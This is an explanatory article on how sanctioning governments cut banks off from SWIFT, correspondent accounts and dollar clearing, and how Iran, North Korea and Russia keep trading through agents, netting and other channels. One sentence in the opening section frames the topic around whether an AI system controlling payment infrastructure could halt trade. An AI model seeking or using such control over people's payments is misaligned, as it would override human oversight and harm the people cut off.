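# Exclusion from payment systems and how sanctioned states work around it

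## How international payments work and who can cut them off

Exclusion from payment systems is an economic sanction in which governments, or companies acting under their laws, stop a country's banks from using the networks through which banks pay one another. The best-known case is removal from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. A bank can also lose its accounts at foreign banks, its access to dollar payments or its connection to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Iran, North Korea and Russia have each lost some of this access since 2012, and all three still trade. People disagree about how much damage exclusion can do to an economy. The answer is also relevant to whether an AI system that controlled payment infrastructure could stop people from trading, or could only make trade slower and more expensive.

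Sanctions on money are older than sanctions on payment networks. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023) trace the change in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*. When the United States sanctioned North Korea in the 1950s, it froze North Korean assets and made dealings illegal for its own residents, but did not target the payment infrastructure. The measures against South Africa in the 1980s mainly targeted investment. Governments began to target payment infrastructure only in the last few decades. These sanctions have wider effects because tourism, remittances and trade in goods all depend on that infrastructure.

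### What money and payment records do for strangers

Suppose a firm in Ghana that sells cocoa wants to buy $100,000 worth of irrigation pumps from a manufacturer in Vietnam. The manufacturer needs steel, and neither it nor its steel supplier has any use for cocoa. Under barter, the Ghanaian firm and the manufacturer could trade only if each wanted the other's goods, in matching amounts and at the same time, which economists call the double coincidence of wants. Money removes this requirement. The manufacturer accepts a dollar balance because its steel supplier will accept the same balance next month.

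Most money of this kind exists only as entries in banks' books. These entries let strangers do business, since the manufacturer can ship the pumps once its own bank has credited its account, without having to judge whether the cocoa firm is honest. But they also make people dependent on banks. Unlike a banknote, which can change hands without anyone's permission, a bank balance moves only when a bank changes its records, and the bank can refuse.

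### One payment, step by step

Banks mostly settle dollar payments with each other on the books of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. Neither the Ghanaian firm's bank in Accra nor the manufacturer's bank in Hanoi has an account there. Few central banks admit foreign banks that have no presence in the country (Switzerland's is an exception, as Cipriani and colleagues note). The Accra and Hanoi banks therefore each keep dollars at a larger bank in New York, called a correspondent bank. The Accra bank's correspondent is Bank A, and the Hanoi bank's is Bank B.

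The Accra bank's record of its money at Bank A is its nostro account, from the Italian for "ours". Bank A's record of the same money is a vostro account, from the Italian for "yours". The balance is an asset for the Accra bank and a debt for Bank A.

The payment then runs as follows.

1. The Ghanaian firm tells the Accra bank to pay. The bank checks the balance, compares the names with sanctions lists and takes $100,000 off the firm's account.
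2. The Accra bank sends Bank A a message over SWIFT. It asks Bank A to take $100,000 from the Accra bank's account and pay it to Bank B, for the Hanoi bank and its customer. So far only information has travelled between the banks.
3. Bank A makes its own checks, reduces the Accra bank's account and enters the payment in one of the two large American systems for dollar payments, Fedwire or CHIPS.
4. The system settles the payment: Bank A's balance falls and Bank B's rises.
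5. Bank B credits the Hanoi bank's account and notifies it, and the Hanoi bank credits the manufacturer.

With invented balances, and leaving out fees, the books look like this if the payment goes through Fedwire:

| Account | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ghanaian firm, at the Accra bank | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Accra bank, at Bank A | $5,000,000 | $4,900,000 |
| Bank A, at the Federal Reserve | $900,000,000 | $899,900,000 |
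| Bank B, at the Federal Reserve | $700,000,000 | $700,100,000 |
| Hanoi bank, at Bank B | $3,000,000 | $3,100,000 |
| Vietnamese manufacturer, at the Hanoi bank | $40,000 | $140,000 |

The payment changed six entries in the banks' books, and no money crossed a border. Each bank's assets and debts changed by the same amount, so the payment only moved wealth from the buyer to the seller. In practice, every correspondent bank charges a fee, so a payment through a longer chain of banks costs more.

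Steps 3 and 4 involve both clearing and settlement. Clearing means working out what the banks owe one another, and settlement means paying those debts by changing the balances in their accounts. On Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve Banks operate, the two happen together. Fedwire settles each payment individually, and the Federal Reserve (2025) describes that settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable".

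CHIPS, which a private company called The Clearing House operates, offsets payments against each other where it can. If Bank B also owes Bank A $80,000 on other customers' business, CHIPS can settle both debts with $20,000 of funds. In 2025 a dollar of funding supported about $26 of payments, according to The Clearing House's description of the system, *CHIPS*. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) shows that 42 participants settled an average of $2.01 trillion each business day in 2025. Every other bank that wants to use CHIPS has to go through one of them.

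Sometimes a payment needs neither system. If the Accra and Hanoi banks both had accounts at Bank A, it could settle the payment by lowering one balance and raising the other. The payment would still pass through a bank subject to American law.

### Four places to refuse a payment

**The messaging network.** SWIFT can disconnect the Accra bank, which then cannot send the message in step 2. The bank's $5 million stays at Bank A. When the European Union barred SWIFT from serving certain Russian banks, the ban at first applied only to SWIFT. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) explained that permitted trade with those banks could continue, so long as their assets were not frozen, if the banks confirmed payment orders by means such as paper, fax or email. These are poor substitutes for SWIFT. Before it existed, banks used Telex, a network of teleprinters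 that carried free text, and one cross-border payment often took more than ten messages. But banks can still make payments without SWIFT, so a ban on messaging alone is weaker than its reputation suggests.

**The correspondent bank.** Bank A can decline the payment or close the Accra bank's account. Losing the account is more serious than losing messaging, because the Accra bank then has no dollars in New York to give instructions about. Bank A answers to the government of the country where it operates, and the authorities there may hold it liable when a bank it serves breaks money-laundering rules.

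A correspondent bank can also withdraw without being ordered to. Checking on a small bank in a risky country is expensive, and the business earns little. Cipriani and colleagues report that by 2019 the world had about 22 percent fewer active correspondent banks than in 2011. Sanctions give banks more reason to withdraw. Banks and firms often refuse business that sanctions permit because they fear penalties or costs, a practice called over-compliance.

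American law governs the dollar clearing systems Fedwire and CHIPS, and every bank that connects to them in the United States. The usual legal basis for sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president power over financial transactions after he declares a national emergency. Most of the emergencies now in force serve as a basis for sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers the rules. Under these rules, a bank may have to reject a payment or "block" it, which means accepting the money and freezing it, so that the payer loses the use of the funds and the seller does not receive them.

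This power reaches foreign companies through the dollar. In 2023 an Indian tobacco company agreed to pay the Treasury $332,500 over tobacco it had shipped from India to North Korea. The goods never passed through the United States, but the customer had paid in dollars, and the payments had gone through American banks. Some legal scholars doubt that international law allows the United States to penalize foreign companies on this basis. In practice, few traders avoid the dollar, which accounted for 86 percent of the value of trade finance on SWIFT at the end of 2020.

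Card networks handle purchases such as a traveller's hotel bill or a shopper's groceries. The network carries a request for approval from the shop's bank to the cardholder's bank, then works out what the banks owe each other. Visa and Mastercard are American companies, so American sanctions bind them. They can also choose to leave a market, as both did in Russia in March 2022. A country can protect purchases at home with a domestic switch, a national centre that routes card payments between its banks, but the cards may still fail abroad.

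### Why SWIFT obeys European law

Banks created SWIFT to prevent any single party from controlling international payment messaging. In the early 1970s Citibank developed its own messaging system, and later told its correspondent banks to adopt it by 31 March 1975. Many refused, particularly in Europe, where banks feared an American monopoly over financial information. According to Cipriani and colleagues, 239 banks from 15 countries founded the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication in 1973 as a cooperative with common standards.

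Swift, a financial messaging cooperative, now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. According to Swift, about 2,400 shareholders, all financial institutions, elect its board of 25 directors. It holds no money and keeps no accounts for its users. It says it has no control over the transactions its messages describe.

Central banks oversee SWIFT. Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads this work at the National Bank of Belgium, writes in *Financial Forum* that the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, formalised the arrangement in 1997 and that it deals mainly with operational risks such as security and reliability. For most of its history, it rested on agreements and persuasion. A Belgian law of 2025, due to take effect in early 2026, adds requirements that the overseers can enforce, according to Vincent Versluys, also of the National Bank of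 Belgium, in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*. None of this gives a central bank a vote on who stays connected. The Bank of Russia joined a wider oversight forum in 2012, but its membership did not prevent Russian banks from being disconnected in 2022.

The EU can cut banks off from SWIFT because SWIFT is a Belgian company and EU regulations apply directly in Belgium. If a regulation forbids messaging services to a named bank, SWIFT must legally comply. Without such a rule, SWIFT has usually refused to act. It kept Myanmar's banks connected in 2004 despite appeals from human rights groups, and in 2014 it resisted pressure to cut off Israeli institutions. In September 2014, the European Parliament urged Russia's exclusion in a non-binding resolution, to which SWIFT objected.

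SWIFT has disconnected banks when neither Belgian nor EU law required it to. In 2017 Belgium withdrew permission for SWIFT to serve North Korean banks that were under United Nations sanctions. A week later SWIFT also disconnected the country's remaining banks, saying that they no longer met its operating criteria but not explaining how.

The other case is Iran in 2018. After leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks it had sanctioned again, or face sanctions itself. The EU had stayed in the agreement, and its law did not require disconnection, but SWIFT cut the banks off. SWIFT describes the step as "regrettable" and says it acted for the stability of the wider financial system. The United States got its way even though formal authority over the network lay in Europe, because SWIFT's members depend on the dollar and SWIFT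 could not risk American penalties.

### The main cut-offs and reconnections

- **March 2012, Iran.** After a decision by EU governments, SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks under EU sanctions, the central bank among them, in what Swift (2012) called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".
- **2014, Crimea.** Russia's annexation of the peninsula brought travel bans, asset freezes and limits on finance but no removal from SWIFT, while Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards in Crimea that December under American sanctions.
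- **January 2016, Iran.** The EU took many Iranian banks off its list under the nuclear agreement, and SWIFT reconnected them.
- **2017, North Korea.** SWIFT disconnected first the banks under UN sanctions and then the rest.
- **November 2018, Iran.** SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks again, under the American threat.
- **March and June 2022, Russia and Belarus.** Following the invasion of Ukraine, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian and three Belarusian banks on 12 March, then three more Russian banks and one more Belarusian bank in June.
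- **June 2025, Syria.** The governor of Syria's central bank told Reuters that a Syrian bank had made the country's first international transfer through SWIFT since the civil war began in 2011.
- **March and July 2025, Russia.** SWIFT disconnected further Russian banks, and in July the EU widened its messaging ban into a ban on any transaction with the listed banks.
- **July 2026, Russia.** The EU added 33 banks to the transaction ban, as Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026) records, which brought the total above 100 by the count in the European Commission's *EU 21st package of sanctions against Russia*.
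- **November 2026, Russia.** The Commission proposed removing about 60 more Russian banks from SWIFT, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

The July 2025 change to a transaction ban matters because it prohibits European banks from dealing with a targeted bank at all. A bank that had lost only its SWIFT connection could still deal with them by fax.

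The EU was still adding banks to the Russian entries four years after the first disconnections, so a good part of the Russian banking system had kept its connection in the meantime. The exclusions of Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2022 were both partial, so neither can show directly what a complete exclusion would do.

### Halt and friction

A halt is a fall in exchange so deep that people cannot get necessities or wages at any price they could pay. Friction means that exchange continues, but more slowly, at higher cost or on a smaller scale. Both terms describe what people can still obtain, so the state of banks' connections is not enough to determine which applies. In July 2026 the European Commission said in *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) that sanctions had "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system". It also described the Russian economy as "slowing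 sharply", so even by the Commission's own account, Russia was experiencing friction rather than a halt.

Total trade is a crude guide to the effects of a payment cutoff, because a 40 percent fall in imports does more harm if it includes insulin than if it consists only of cars. Better evidence would be the physical quantity of food, medicine and fuel that reaches households, and the share of wages that arrives on time in a form workers can spend. Prices help to interpret these quantities by distinguishing friction, where an importer can get a shipment by paying 10 percent more to cover an intermediary's fee, from a halt, where a higher offer gets nothing. Duration also matters, since a country with two months of grain in store can lose its payment system for a week without anyone having to go hungry. Friction and a halt can also occur at the same time. For example, oil exports may continue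 at a discount while hospitals can't find a bank willing to handle an order for a particular drug.

Payment data can show how much banks' connections have weakened, but not what happened to households. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) studies correspondent relationships during the sanctions of 2021 to 2026. Sanctioned banks lost correspondents, but they often kept some access to the major currencies through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries. The payment for the pump order would pass through four or five banks instead of two, and each would charge a fee and could refuse the payment.

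Showing that sanctions caused such losses is harder than counting them, because sanctions tend to coincide with wars, embargoes and falling currencies. An earlier version of *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* therefore compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned banks in the same country, which faced the same war and recession. But the study's own results show that, where sanctions grew sharply, unsanctioned banks lost Western connections too, probably because foreign banks had become wary of the whole country. The comparison leaves out this shared damage, so it probably understates how much Western access the country lost.

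There are three competing views of what exclusion from payment systems can achieve. The first is that payment access is a chokepoint, a facility that most exchange passes through and that one party can close, and that closing it can bring an economy to a halt. The second is that buyers and sellers who want to trade will find another way to pay, so exclusion does little more than raise their costs. The third is that the outcome depends on banks, traders and governments outside the dispute, which may keep dealing with the target or may stop for fear of secondary sanctions (penalties on foreigners who deal with the target).

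## The view that exclusion can stop an economy

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, European finance ministers met in Paris and discussed removing Russian banks from SWIFT. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, called SWIFT "the financial nuclear weapon" and said that anyone holding such a weapon had to be careful, according to Agence Europe's *Finance Ministers assess whether to exclude Russia from Swift international banking system*. The Financial Express' *Cutting Russia off SWIFT is 'very last resort', says French finance minister* (2022) reports that he regarded its use as a last resort. Just over two weeks later, SWIFT disconnected only seven Russian banks.

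Specialists on Iran had made similar but more measured claims ten years earlier. Patrick Clawson, research director of the Washington Institute, a Middle East policy think tank, called SWIFT's disconnection of Iranian banks the most substantive measure so far against Iran's financial institutions. In the institute's *Impact of SWIFT decision immediate, significant* (2012), he called it "equal to if not more significant than earlier sanctions against Iranian oil".

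Mark Dubowitz, who ran the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, called the cutoff "a big deal" but "not a sanctions silver bullet" in WRTI's *New Sanction Severely Limits Iran's Global Commerce*. A buyer could still pay for even a $200 million tanker of oil, for example through a transfer between accounts that Iran's oil ministry and a Japanese refinery held at the same bank. Dubowitz also said it was very hard to judge whether Iran had enough foreign currency to support the rial and run a modern country, because the government kept its finances secret.

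By 2018 Dubowitz was less cautious. In *SWIFT Sanctions* (2018), he called the 2012 disconnection "a crippling step that endangered Iran's economy". He was arguing for a second disconnection at the time, and the evidence he collected is too weak to support the word "crippling". Timothy Geithner, who was treasury secretary in 2012, had described the combined impact of the SWIFT and oil sanctions, so his statement doesn't isolate the effect of losing SWIFT. A researcher whom Dubowitz quotes described friction in payments, saying that Iranian companies had turned to hawala, a trust-based way of transferring money outside banks, and that this made transactions slower and more expensive.

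US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a much stronger claim on 24 August 2026, about six months into the American war with Iran. He announced a campaign to cut every economic lifeline Iran had left. According to the White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), he said Iran could either rejoin the world economy or face "complete global isolation and a subsistence economy". He was the only one of these four men to describe anything close to a halt.

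### How one order spreads

The argument has four steps.

1. Nearly all trade between strangers requires payment.
2. Nearly all cross-border payments pass through a small number of institutions, most of which need dollars.
3. Each of these institutions would lose far more by losing access to the dollar than by losing one customer.
4. A government therefore only has to punish or threaten a few banks, and the others will refuse the target's business without an order.

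Juan Zarate, who worked on financial sanctions at the US Treasury and in George W. Bush's White House, gave an early account of the last two steps. Zarate (2013) argued in *The Coming Financial Wars* that banks' own assessment of risk persuades them much more than governments' policy decisions do. When governments appear to be isolating someone, he wrote, "the banks will fall into line". He also described a feedback loop in which customers whom banks have turned away resort to more evasive methods, which look more suspicious and lead more banks to turn them away.

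Stuart Levey, a Treasury official, applied this method to Iran from 2006. The United States had banned its own companies from trading with Iran a decade earlier and had little left to prohibit at home, so Levey visited the heads of more than 100 foreign banks and showed them declassified intelligence about how Iran was using banks like theirs. If that did not persuade them, he could threaten their access to the dollar. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official who wrote a history of these campaigns, describes the visits in ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*.

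A senior executive at the British bank Standard Chartered reportedly asked what right Americans had to tell the rest of the world not to deal with Iranians, according to the London Review of Books' *Chokepoints*. American authorities later fined the bank about $1 billion. In 2010 Congress made the threat of exclusion more credible with a law that required secondary sanctions on Iran's business partners. Fishman says that doing business across borders without dollars is like trying to travel without a passport.

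He also compares the dollar to the Bosphorus, the strait through which ancient Athens imported grain. Sparta blockaded it and starved the Athenians into submission. The blockade worked because Athens had no adequate substitute for that grain. The comparison holds only if a sanctioned country has no other way to pay for what it needs. The four steps depend on this assumption but do not prove it.

### Banco Delta Asia and North Korea's $24 million

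On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in the Chinese territory of Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". It accused the bank of handling the proceeds of North Korean counterfeiting and drug smuggling, and proposed a rule that would bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for it. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money before the rule became final, and Macau's monetary authority took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, according to NCNK's *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia*, a chronology from a group that promotes engagement with the country. The Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal* puts the frozen money at $24 million, a small sum even for North Korea.

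The larger effect came from other banks. In December 2005 the Treasury advised American banks to guard against North Korean business and encouraged foreign banks to do the same. By Levey's count, at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with the country by April 2006. China's diplomats continued to support North Korea, but the state-owned Bank of China froze North Korean accounts in Macau, according to a Hoover Institution review of Zarate's memoir. A North Korean negotiator told an American official, "You finally found a way to hurt us."

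All this happened before the U.S. Department of the Treasury issued its final order to American banks on 14 March 2007, according to its *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*.

By then the United States wanted North Korea to have the money back, because the dispute was holding up a nuclear agreement. On 19 March the Treasury announced that the funds would be released. The rule covered only dealings between Banco Delta Asia and American banks, so Macau was free to unfreeze the accounts. But no bank would accept the money directly from Banco Delta Asia, for fear that the Treasury would punish it. In May the American bank Wachovia considered handling the transfer, but it never did.

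The money moved only after the Treasury promised no penalties, and even then it had to go through central banks. It went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 14 June, then to Russia's central bank and on to a Russian commercial bank. It reached North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank on 25 June, 14 weeks after the announcement.

This is strong evidence for the fourth step, because a measure against one bank led many others to withdraw, and the government that had frightened them could not bring them back just by giving permission. It is much weaker evidence that exclusion can stop an economy. The United States had said that North Korea could collect the money in cash, but North Korea insisted on a bank transfer, apparently to show that it could still use the financial system. North Korea also tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, while the accounts were frozen.

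### The BNP Paribas penalty

The threat of American penalties did not deter every bank at first. Between 2004 and 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned customers and concealed their involvement. About $6.4 billion was for Sudanese customers, $1.7 billion for Cuban customers and at least $650 million for business tied to Iran. The bank continued even after its own lawyers told it the payments were illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

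In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $8.97 billion, then the largest financial penalty in any criminal case. New York's financial regulator also required 13 employees to leave the bank, including its group chief operating officer. For one year, the business lines most involved could not clear dollars through the bank's New York branch.

The penalty was about as large as the payments. If the bank had earned 1 percent on them, or $88 million, the penalty would have been roughly 100 times its earnings. A bank that expected the same treatment would expect to profit from such business only if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 1 percent. Losing access to dollar clearing would make the business even less attractive.

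Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said that this was his office's seventh major sanctions case against a large international bank since 2009. He said the seven cases had brought in about $12 billion and produced "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". Vance was judging his own work, but later evidence is consistent with his claim. *The Proliferation of Sanction Regimes* (Giumelli 2025) reports that virtually every firm now has a compliance office or uses consultants to deal with sanctions. Matvos and Neiman's finding that unsanctioned banks in heavily sanctioned countries also lost Western connections is consistent with it too.

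The case also shows that sanctioned customers can evade exclusion on a large scale. One bank gave them access to billions of dollars for eight years, although it had a branch in New York and was under American supervision. The third step of the argument depends on banks believing they will be caught, and before the large penalties some evidently did not expect to be.

### Why permitted goods go unpaid

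Sanctions on Iran have generally exempted food and medicine, but over-compliance can leave even these orders unpaid.

Suppose a Tehran importer orders $500,000 of a cancer drug, and a European bank would earn 1 percent, or $5,000, for handling the payment. The bank has to find out who owns the importer, which Iranian bank holds its money and whether anyone on a sanctions list is involved in the shipment. If these checks cost $8,000 in staff and lawyers' time, the bank loses $3,000 on a legal payment, even before counting the risk of a penalty for a mistake. Refusing all Iranian business is cheaper than checking which payments are allowed. Every other bank involved in the payment makes a similar calculation.

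Zarate warned that major banks might stop providing "risky" services to avoid fines, and that governments might be relying too much on financial sanctions, according to FinTech Futures' *… and financial warfare is unleashed*. He added that banks better at assessing risk could pick up the business that others refused, which would weaken the effect he had described.

Over-compliance extends beyond banks. When a Western price cap on Russian oil took effect in December 2022, Turkish maritime officials were so nervous about violating it that dozens of tankers backed up at the Bosphorus. Fishman says the US Treasury needed days of diplomacy to persuade them to let the ships cross.

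An importer also needs foreign currency, and sanctions can block access to it. The economist Nader Habibi told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Iran could not bring home several billion dollars of oil revenue held in accounts in China, South Korea and other countries (Jacobson, 2026).

Iranian doctors and patients reported shortages of some imported medicines after the sanctions of 2012 and again after those of 2018. Banks' refusal to handle permitted payments was probably one cause, but the rial was also falling, which made imports more expensive. The long delay over North Korea's money is clearer evidence that banks refuse such payments, although it didn't involve medicine.

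Iranians faced severe hardship in 2026. Food and drink prices in July were more than 128 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026), and a taxi driver said his family had given up fruit and protein. For a family like his, the economy is closer to a halt than the International Monetary Fund's forecast of a 5.4 percent fall in national output suggests. But these figures don't isolate the effect of exclusion from payment systems, because an American naval blockade had cut off most of Iran's oil income since April and the country was at war.

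### How complete exclusion has to be

The concessions that supporters of this view make are mostly about leakage or overuse. Zarate wrote that targets were already adapting, and that American financial power would weaken if the dollar did. Dubowitz urged policymakers to hesitate before using SWIFT exclusion in fast-changing crises. Blockworks' *Someday, the Age of Economic Warfare will end* reports that Fishman compares financial sanctions to antibiotics, which are effective in high doses but lose potency with overuse.

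Bessent promised a "zero-leakage approach" in August 2026 but did not say which countries might face secondary sanctions. "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" he asked (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran's largest trading partners are China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The most powerful version of the threat, cutting a large Chinese bank off from the dollar, is also the hardest to carry out because it would disrupt a great deal of trade unrelated to Iran.

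Three months later, the Treasury said that Iranian exchange houses and front companies were still moving billions of dollars through the international financial system and supporting much of the country's remaining foreign trade (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies*, 2026). The pressure on Iran was nonetheless severe. Fitzgerald (2026) reported on 2 December, in *US Treasury says progress made in isolating Iran's economy*, that the rial had recently fallen to a record low of three million to the dollar. It had lost about a third of its dollar value since Bessent launched the campaign.

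### What the view predicts

If exclusion can stop an economy, import volumes should collapse within months of a nearly complete cutoff, once stocks run out, and offering higher prices should not restore them. Imports of exempt goods and imports paid for through unsanctioned banks should also fall. Banks should withdraw even in countries that oppose the sanctions, as the Bank of China did in Macau when little was at stake. A much harder test is whether Chinese, Turkish and Emirati banks would give up trade with a whole economy.

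When an economy survives a partial exclusion, supporters of this view can attribute its survival to the channels that remained open. If they always do so, no evidence could count against the view. A fairer test is to compare successive rounds of sanctions on the same country. If the open channels keep the economy going, closing the last few should do more damage than closing the first few. If each round does less damage than the one before, traders are probably finding new channels faster than governments can close the old ones.

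SWIFT's reconnection of Iranian banks in January 2016 is another test of this view. An American official whom Dubowitz quotes said in 2015 that without SWIFT, Iran had nowhere to spend the money it gained from sanctions relief. If the lack of a connection was the main obstacle, trade should have recovered soon after the banks were reconnected. If foreign banks still stayed away, fear of penalties was the bigger obstacle.

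A government's refusal to give in is not evidence against this view, because a government can hold out even when its economy has stopped. In August 2026 analysts saw little sign that Iran was close to giving in, and thought its leaders might take a long time to respond even as the economy got much worse.

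## The view that exclusion only raises the cost of trade

In 2024, commissions on Russian payments to China ran as high as 12 percent. Trade between the two countries still reached a record $245 billion that year, according to Asia-Plus' *Russia and China bypass secondary sanctions using netting payment system* (2025), which cites Reuters. People who think exclusion only raises costs regard this as the normal result. They compare exclusion to a tax, which makes purchases more expensive and discourages some, but still lets buyers willing to pay it get the goods.

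Several scholars have made parts of this argument, though they might not agree that exclusion only raises the cost of trade. Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, who runs the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation, a London research group, comes closest. His *Resistance is simple, resilience is complex* (2024) disputes the common belief that sanctions since 2008 have isolated Iran from the world economy. According to the European Leadership Network, he and Axel Hellman had earlier described how several European banks used "ad hoc messaging systems" to keep working with Iranian banks during the first SWIFT ban. But he accepts that sanctions slowed foreign investment and the arrival of new technology, and argues in *The Inflation Weapon* (2022) that they harm Iranian households through inflation.

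Nicholas Mulder, a historian at Cornell University, writes about sanctions in general rather than SWIFT. In *The Sanctions Weapon* (2022), he says that modern sanctions can cause greater commercial losses than ever before, but that evasion and diverting trade to other countries can weaken them. One of his examples is Italy, which invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and was then sanctioned by about 52 states. Italian exports fell by 47 percent in five months, then steadied at about two-thirds of their earlier level. The United States and Germany had not joined the sanctions, so Italy could still import coal and oil, and it went on to conquer Ethiopia.

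Two other authors emphasise that targets adapt. Daniel McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* warns that sanctions may lose strength with use as American adversaries find ways to reduce the costs, but does not conclude that the dollar's position is under threat. In a 2023 Brookings interview, *Why US economic sanctions often fail*, Agathe Demarais, then a forecaster at the Economist Intelligence Unit, says that countries "vaccinate themselves" by trading in other currencies and building alternatives to SWIFT. She also says there that the 2012 cutoff left Iran in "complete financial isolation" and that the sanctions on Russia are "extremely effective". She therefore supports the claim about adaptation but not the view as a whole.

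### Why someone will arrange the payment

When a bank loses its connections to payment systems, its customers and their foreign suppliers would still gain from trading. Suppose a Chinese factory sells machines for $1 million that a Russian firm could resell for $1.2 million. If the Russian firm's bank cannot pay the factory, the firm loses a possible gain of $200,000. A payment agent, which pays foreign suppliers for customers whose own banks cannot, could charge $100,000 and still leave the firm with a gain of $100,000. Other agents would then have a reason to offer the same service for less.

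Competition can't push the commission below the agent's own costs, which include the risk of losing money:

lowest commission = handling cost + (chance of a loss × size of the loss)

If an agent spends $5,000 handling a $1 million payment and there is a 1 percent chance that someone freezes the money on the way, the agent must charge at least $15,000, or 1.5 percent, to break even. If stricter enforcement raises that chance to 5 percent, the minimum rises to $55,000.

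The same formula explains why a large bank refuses the business. Suppose its dollar business is worth $10 billion and handling the payment creates a one in 10,000 chance of losing that business. The expected loss is $1 million, as much as the whole invoice, so no commission the customer could afford would be enough. A small firm that exists only to make such payments has no dollar business to lose. Such firms are a gap in the argument that exclusion can stop an economy, which depends on refusals by the main institutions being enough. But the small firm needs an account somewhere, so at least one bank has to accept the risk or fail to notice it.

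Handling costs should fall as a route becomes established, because the agent has already opened the accounts and checked the regular customers. Banks can also reduce the amount of money crossing the border. Asia-Plus describes a system called The China Track, in which large sanctioned Russian banks each use several agents, some for export payments and some for import payments, and offset the two. If Chinese buyers owe Russian exporters 100 million yuan and Russian importers owe Chinese suppliers 90 million, only 10 million has to move between the countries.

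On this account, commissions should jump when a government makes the business riskier and then drift down as agents adapt.

### The cost as a tariff

Suppose a Russian importer owes a Chinese supplier $1 million. It pays a commission and loses 1 percent converting roubles into yuan. The supplier ships only after the money arrives, which takes four weeks. The importer borrows the money for those four weeks at 20 percent a year, which costs $1,000,000 × 0.20 × 28/365, or about $15,300. The exchange loss, the delay and the interest rate are assumptions. The commission rates come from press reports. The middle of the usual range in mid-2024 was 4 percent, the highest rate reported for that year was 12 percent, and the lowest reported in 2026 was 0.2 percent.

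| Cost of paying a $1 million invoice | 4% commission | 12% commission | 0.2% commission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commission | $40,000 | $120,000 | $2,000 |
| Exchange loss | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Interest during the delay | $15,300 | $15,300 | $15,300 |
| Total | $65,300 | $145,300 | $27,300 |
| Equivalent tariff | 6.5% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

An importer that expected to make $100,000 on the deal would still make about $35,000 at a 4 percent commission, but would lose about $45,000 at 12 percent unless it could raise its prices. If all its competitors face the same costs, they can all pass them on to Russian shoppers.

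How much trade the tax prevents depends on how buyers respond. If they buy 1 percent less for each 1 percent increase in cost, a 6.5 percent tax reduces purchases by about 6 percent. If they buy 4 percent less, purchases fall by more than a fifth. Russian buyers had lost many of their Western suppliers, so they probably had fewer alternatives to Chinese goods. The record trade with China in 2024 is therefore consistent with a substantial tax, and some of that trade may have moved from Europe.

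A real tariff would do less damage than a payment cost of the same size. The Russian government would collect the tariff and could spend the money, whereas commissions go to agents and interest goes to lenders. Importers also know a tariff in advance but can't predict payment costs. A government can exempt medicine from a tariff, but payment costs fall on medicine even when the sanctions exempt it.

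### Payments from Russia to China

After the disconnections of 2022, Russian firms used the yuan much more, and improvised payment routes began to appear, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. Conditions worsened after late 2023, when the United States extended its secondary sanctions to foreign banks that handled certain Russian business. In June 2024 it also sanctioned the Moscow Exchange.

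By July 2024 agents were handling about 30 percent of payments between Russia and China, for an average commission of 3 to 5 percent and sometimes as much as 10 percent, according to a source of the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Some 80% of Russian payments to China returned amid increasing Western pressure* (2024). Russia Matters' *The Rise of Russia's Foreign Trade Middlemen* (2024) reports that the share of all Russia's cross-border payments involving middlemen rose from less than 20 percent at the start of the summer to up to 80 percent by the autumn. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that agents were handling a large share of payments within months of the new sanctions.

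The failure rate helps to explain why firms paid these commissions. The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks reject about 80% of Russian yuan payments, media reports* describes how Chinese banks often held a payment for several weeks and then rejected it without giving a reason, and the payer lost the commission and conversion fees. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of failing, a firm needs five attempts on average. At three weeks each, these take 15 weeks, and the interest on $1 million at 20 percent a year comes to about $57,500. An agent who charges 4 percent and takes four weeks costs $55,300 in commission and interest, slightly less even before counting the fees lost on failed attempts.

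Payment delays affect exporters too. Payment problems peaked in 2024, but in September 2025 an executive at the Russian metals producer Nornickel said that Chinese banks were still delaying payments for Russian goods by up to four weeks (Reuters, *Russian Exporters Suffer Continuing Chinese Payment Delays*, 2025).

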